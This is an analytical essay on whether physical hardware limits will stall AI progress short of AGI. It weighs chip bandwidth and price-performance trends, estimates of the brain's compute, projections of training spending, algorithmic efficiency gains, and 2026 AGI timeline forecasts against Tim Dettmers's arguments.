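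The table also shows that arithmetic has outpaced memory bandwidth mostly because chips now use fewer bits for each number, which also means fewer bytes to read. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing, low-precision compute rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while bandwidth rose 11-fold. At 16 bits, arithmetic rose only about 13-fold. From the B200 to Rubin, bandwidth rose faster than 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips worldwide is also growing faster than their total compute, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold.

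### What a dollar buys

A laboratory's budget depends on the chips it buys, which include chips from Google, Amazon and others. Epoch AI calculated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's peak speed by its precision in bits, so doubling speed by halving precision does not count as an improvement. This removes most of the gain from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

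Performance per dollar still grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Anyone who looked only at the first 18 months could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

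Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with its GB300, from 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. That is also 49 per cent a year, although part of the gain comes from Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked and which Dettmers counts as a one-off feature.

The correction for precision is also incomplete. The GB300 is about six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, although halving the bits twice would normally make a chip only four times as fast. Epoch AI's measure counts the extra speed as real improvement, yet at 16 bits the GB300 is no faster than the cheaper GB200. Rating the GB300 by its 16-bit speed would lower the average for the end of 2025 by nearly a fifth, but the average would still be about twice that of early 2023.

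Chip prices also include profit margins. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times. But the TPU figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would rise without any advance in chip technology. Dettmers's physical argument can't rule out such gains, though they would also end once the margin was gone.

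### Capacity to run agents

All these comparisons use peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to inference. Epoch AI's Jason Li therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Li applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Li attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow.

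Dividing one figure by the other shows that each unit of arithmetic could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is strong evidence against Dettmers's view that only trivial improvements remain, because the result includes the effect of data movement, which he says peak figures leave out.

Nvidia reports a much larger jump for Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that the rack, when running coding agents, produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack, at as little as a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Rubin has less than three times the GB300's memory bandwidth, so faster memory alone cannot explain the gain.

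The size of the gain probably depends heavily on the kind of work. An agent adds the results of each step to the input for the next, so its key-value cache keeps growing. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations can fill the HBM, and the server then has to move parts of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. A rack that handles this well can outperform an older one by far more than the chip specifications suggest. The 30-fold figure is a best case for one type of work, and there is no reason to expect training to speed up nearly as much. Dettmers did predict gains from better cache handling in racks, but a gain this large makes it harder to describe them as the last small improvements left.

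### How much room physics leaves

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much more arithmetic chips could do per joule. For present technology, it adopts Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of a gain of about 200-fold. Part of that gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips already support.

Forethought uses the Landauer limit to estimate how efficient technology beyond today's could become. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, which destroys at least 8 bits.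 Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, and gets a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It puts today's chips at about 10¹³, which leaves room for a gain of roughly a million-fold or slightly more. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

The limit covers only erasure, and most of the energy a real chip uses goes to other things. By Dally's figure, sending one bit along a millimetre of wire takes 0.1 picojoules, about 35 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing it. Approaching the limit would require a radically different way of moving data, so the million-fold figure is a poor guide to chips that anyone knows how to build.

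The 200-fold figure is more relevant to Dettmers's argument. It leaves a lot of room for improvement, but that improvement could be slow. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit operations per watt rose fivefold in seven years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 23 years.

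## Would slower hardware gains keep AI short of AGI?

A limit on compute rules out AGI only if AGI needs more compute than the limit allows. In the 2025 essay, Dettmers doesn't estimate how much compute AGI needs, though he gave a number ten years earlier. His conclusion therefore would not follow even if he were right about the chips.

### How much compute a brain needs

In his 2015 blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers estimated that running the algorithms of a human brain takes at least 10²¹ operations a second, and concluded that runaway machine intelligence was unlikely this century. A neuron receives signals through thousands of connections, called synapses, spread over branching fibres. The estimate is so large mostly because Dettmers in effect counted one operation for every combination of a synapse, a branch, one of the synapse's five latest moments and one of the branch's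 five latest moments.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that a simulation doesn't need to compute most of these combinations. Only the summed effect of a synapse matters at a distant branch, so a simulation can handle each synapse once and each branch once. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 50 branches, that takes about 10,000 operations instead of 500,000. A simulation can also keep a running record of a neuron's state instead of going back over its past, and most synapses are silent at any moment. Byrnes's corrections lowered the figure about 50,000-fold, but he meant them as an argument against Dettmers's number and didn't offer his own estimate.

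Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses a second and that each requires 1 to 100 operations. Byrnes prefers the low end of both ranges and thinks 10¹⁴ operations a second would be more than enough. He would reduce the requirement by perhaps another factor of 100, because a program that uses the brain's methods need not simulate its cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them. He admits he has no justification for the size of that last reduction. He also assumes that the right algorithm is already known, though nobody knows it yet.

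Byrnes also cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median estimate from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷. The table converts the estimates into numbers of Nvidia B200 chips running at their peak 16-bit speed.

| Estimate | Operations a second | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers (2015) | at least 10²¹ | 400,000 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 120 |
| Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | up to 40 |
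| Byrnes (2023) | 10¹⁴ | 0.04 |

Even the highest of these is about the capacity of one large data centre. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an analysis of where AI's compute will come from, Vladimir Nesov expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of this generation in 2026, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second. Dettmers cares most about a separate question, whether so many chips could exchange data fast enough to work as one brain.

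Training an AGI is a harder test of hardware than running one. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performs 10³⁰ operations by the age of thirty by Dettmers's estimate, 10²⁶ at the top of Carlsmith's range and 10²³ by Byrnes's estimate. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A ceiling on training compute near today's level would therefore block AGI if the brain does as much computation as Dettmers thinks. It could also block AGI if machines continue to learn much less efficiently than people, as language models do now, needing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

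### An earlier deadline

Dettmers returned to the subject around 2020, five years after the blog post by his own count, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. He called AGI physically impossible with classical computers because structures cannot be smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, and signals cannot travel faster than light. He expected computing to hit all these limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much further. He thought a hundredfold gain in capability was realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. Adding more chips would not help much either, he argued, because networks of chips scale badly.

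If he meant compute, single chips have stayed within that allowance. The B200 is eight times as fast at 16 bits as the A100 of 2020. But the largest training systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, by Nesov's figures, and models kept improving. The systems grew that much because the chips became eight times as fast and companies connected nearly twenty times as many of them.

Dettmers was using a strict standard, under which an AGI must not make silly mistakes. He did not rule out AI that makes such mistakes but still outperforms people on average, and he roughly agreed with another researcher's forecast for it. Even so, in the comment he made much the same argument as in the 2025 essay and set a similar deadline, which passed without a plateau. That is a good reason to give his new dates less weight, though it does not show that the limits aren't real.

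### Better chips and more chips

A laboratory can get more compute by buying better chips or by buying more of them. Nesov separates the two by treating training compute as spending multiplied by what each dollar buys:

- OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. The step from there to Abilene works out at 3.55-fold growth a year.
- Price-performance accounts for about 1.4-fold a year, slightly below the 49 per cent that Epoch AI measured.
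- Spending accounts for most of the rest. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, which is 2.35-fold growth a year.

If Dettmers is right and price-performance stops improving altogether, compute would still grow about 2.5-fold a year (3.55 divided by 1.4) as long as spending kept growing at its current pace. If chips kept improving but spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. A halt in spending growth would therefore slow compute growth much more than a halt in chip improvement. Dettmers's claim about chips matters most after spending has levelled off, because compute would then have no other source of growth.

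Nesov thinks spending will level off in the late 2020s. At the current pace, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he finds borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

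This forecast assumes that AI does not achieve a transformative commercial success first. He also sees two more obstacles. The first is a shortage of training text. Many current models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. He calculates that a training run of the size possible in 2028 might ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, far more than exist. The second is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. In one experiment he cites, trained models did better than the original models when given few attempts at a problem, but the originals overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts.

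Nesov's position lies between Dettmers and the forecasters who expect AGI within a couple of years. He agrees with Dettmers that rapid scaling will end soon, but he puts the end a year or more later and attributes it more to money than to physics. He also expects slow growth to continue afterwards. In a 2026 post, Nesov described the same pattern in the total size of models. He put the possible size at about 2 trillion weights in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

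Spending has not levelled off so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). That growth looks hard to finance for long. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

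The world's supply of AI computing power is also growing more slowly than it did. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Better chips help sustain this growth. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing power each year, buyers need to spend only 1.7 times as much as the year before to get 2.5 times the computing power. Without that improvement, they would need to spend 2.5 times as much.

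The compute used in the largest training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year either. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the largest runs would eventually need all of it. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a run that lasts too long is out of date before it finishes, and Epoch thinks this could slow growth after 2027. Compute growth is therefore quite likely to slow somewhat near Dettmers's dates.

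### Getting more from the same compute

Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic progress into *effective compute*, the compute used multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that old and new models often have no test results in common, so Ho's team used the results that did overlap to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α that reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The team then compared how much compute earlier and later models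 needed to reach the same capability.

Sixfold annual algorithmic progress, combined with Nesov's 3.55-fold annual growth in compute, gives 21-fold annual growth in effective compute. If chips stopped improving, effective compute would still grow about 15-fold a year. If compute stopped growing altogether, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, provided algorithmic progress kept its pace.

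That last condition is doubtful, because some new methods help much more at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Switching to the transformer had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and by 28 in runs of 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated to a factor of 91 for the runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Some of the progress credited to better methods therefore comes from more compute, and Ho's sixfold figure probably overstates how fast laboratories could progress with a fixed amount of it.

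In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the point but thinks the effect is small for the figures AI companies use internally. He guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to change much. He calls on them to publish the data, which would help settle the question.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. The strongest model, sold as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations,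 as Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about the figures.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 80 million hours at 35 per cent of its peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs $160 million. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, so a final training run of this size would use about 0.4 per cent of a year's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other training. A company spending this much could make its runs many times larger on hardware it already has, which is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that scaling was about to become physically infeasible.

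The same figures support his warning that research and software might improve models more than extra hardware would, which seems to have happened at Anthropic. But faster software progress also weakens his conclusion that stalled hardware would stop progress. Compute still matters because researchers need it to find and test better methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

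### Has progress levelled off?

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign through November 2026 of the plateau that Dettmers suspected. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the same approach as Ho's team. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before laboratories taught models to reason at length. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra from September. At the earlier rate, the gain would have been two or three points. Epoch AI cautions that this is a single data point.

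A steady rise in points is consistent with Dettmers's principle that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources, because effective compute grew exponentially over the same period. But the rise does not fit his expectation that those resources were about to run out, although the period he gave for this has not ended.

Narrow preparation can also raise benchmark scores, so results outside benchmarks matter. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

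The proof is also relevant to Nesov's doubts about reinforcement learning. In 2025 he saw no public evidence that its benefits extended far beyond competition mathematics and coding. Open research problems are well beyond competition mathematics, but their answers can still be checked, which makes them well suited to this kind of training. Solving them is weaker evidence about work such as managing people or judging which research is worth doing.

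### The case for AGI soon

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move much faster than Dettmers or Nesov does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its November forecast, avoid the term AGI and define two milestones:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027.
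- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Their probabilities for its arrival before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The second milestone is closer to what most forecasters mean by AGI, but neither milestone requires the physical work in Dettmers's definition.

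In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use effective compute as the compute input to their main model and estimate how much of it a company would need to automate coding. Their preferred method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They work out how long the amount of uplift above 1 takes to double, then extend the trend to the level they associate with full automation. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next. In the model, automation then speeds up the search for better algorithms.

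Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute to slow, but they think automated research will more than make up for the slowdown. Their main disagreement with Dettmers is therefore about what software can achieve with limited hardware.

Lifland's group takes its main evidence from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland's group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They used this figure in several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027, or later if they also assumed that the speed-up had been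 only 1.2-fold in May.

Another method tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete instead of compute. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that this length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. GPT-5's level is roughly two hours, so reaching a working month would take a little over six doublings. AI would reach that length around the end of 2027 at the faster pace, or in spring 2029 at the slower pace.

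But completing a month-long programming task would not make a system AGI, and Lifland's group says it is unclear what task length would correspond even to automated coding. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are rapidly improving at the skills needed for AI research and that this improvement is becoming harder to measure.

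The best reason to doubt the November forecast is that so much of it depends on one estimate by METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed as confidential. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that it would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the true figure were 1.3-fold and AI caused the same share of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold.

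Three months earlier, the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November below 4 per cent. They responded mainly by revising the model, but such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the speed-up estimate. Their record is another reason for doubt. By their own grading, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.
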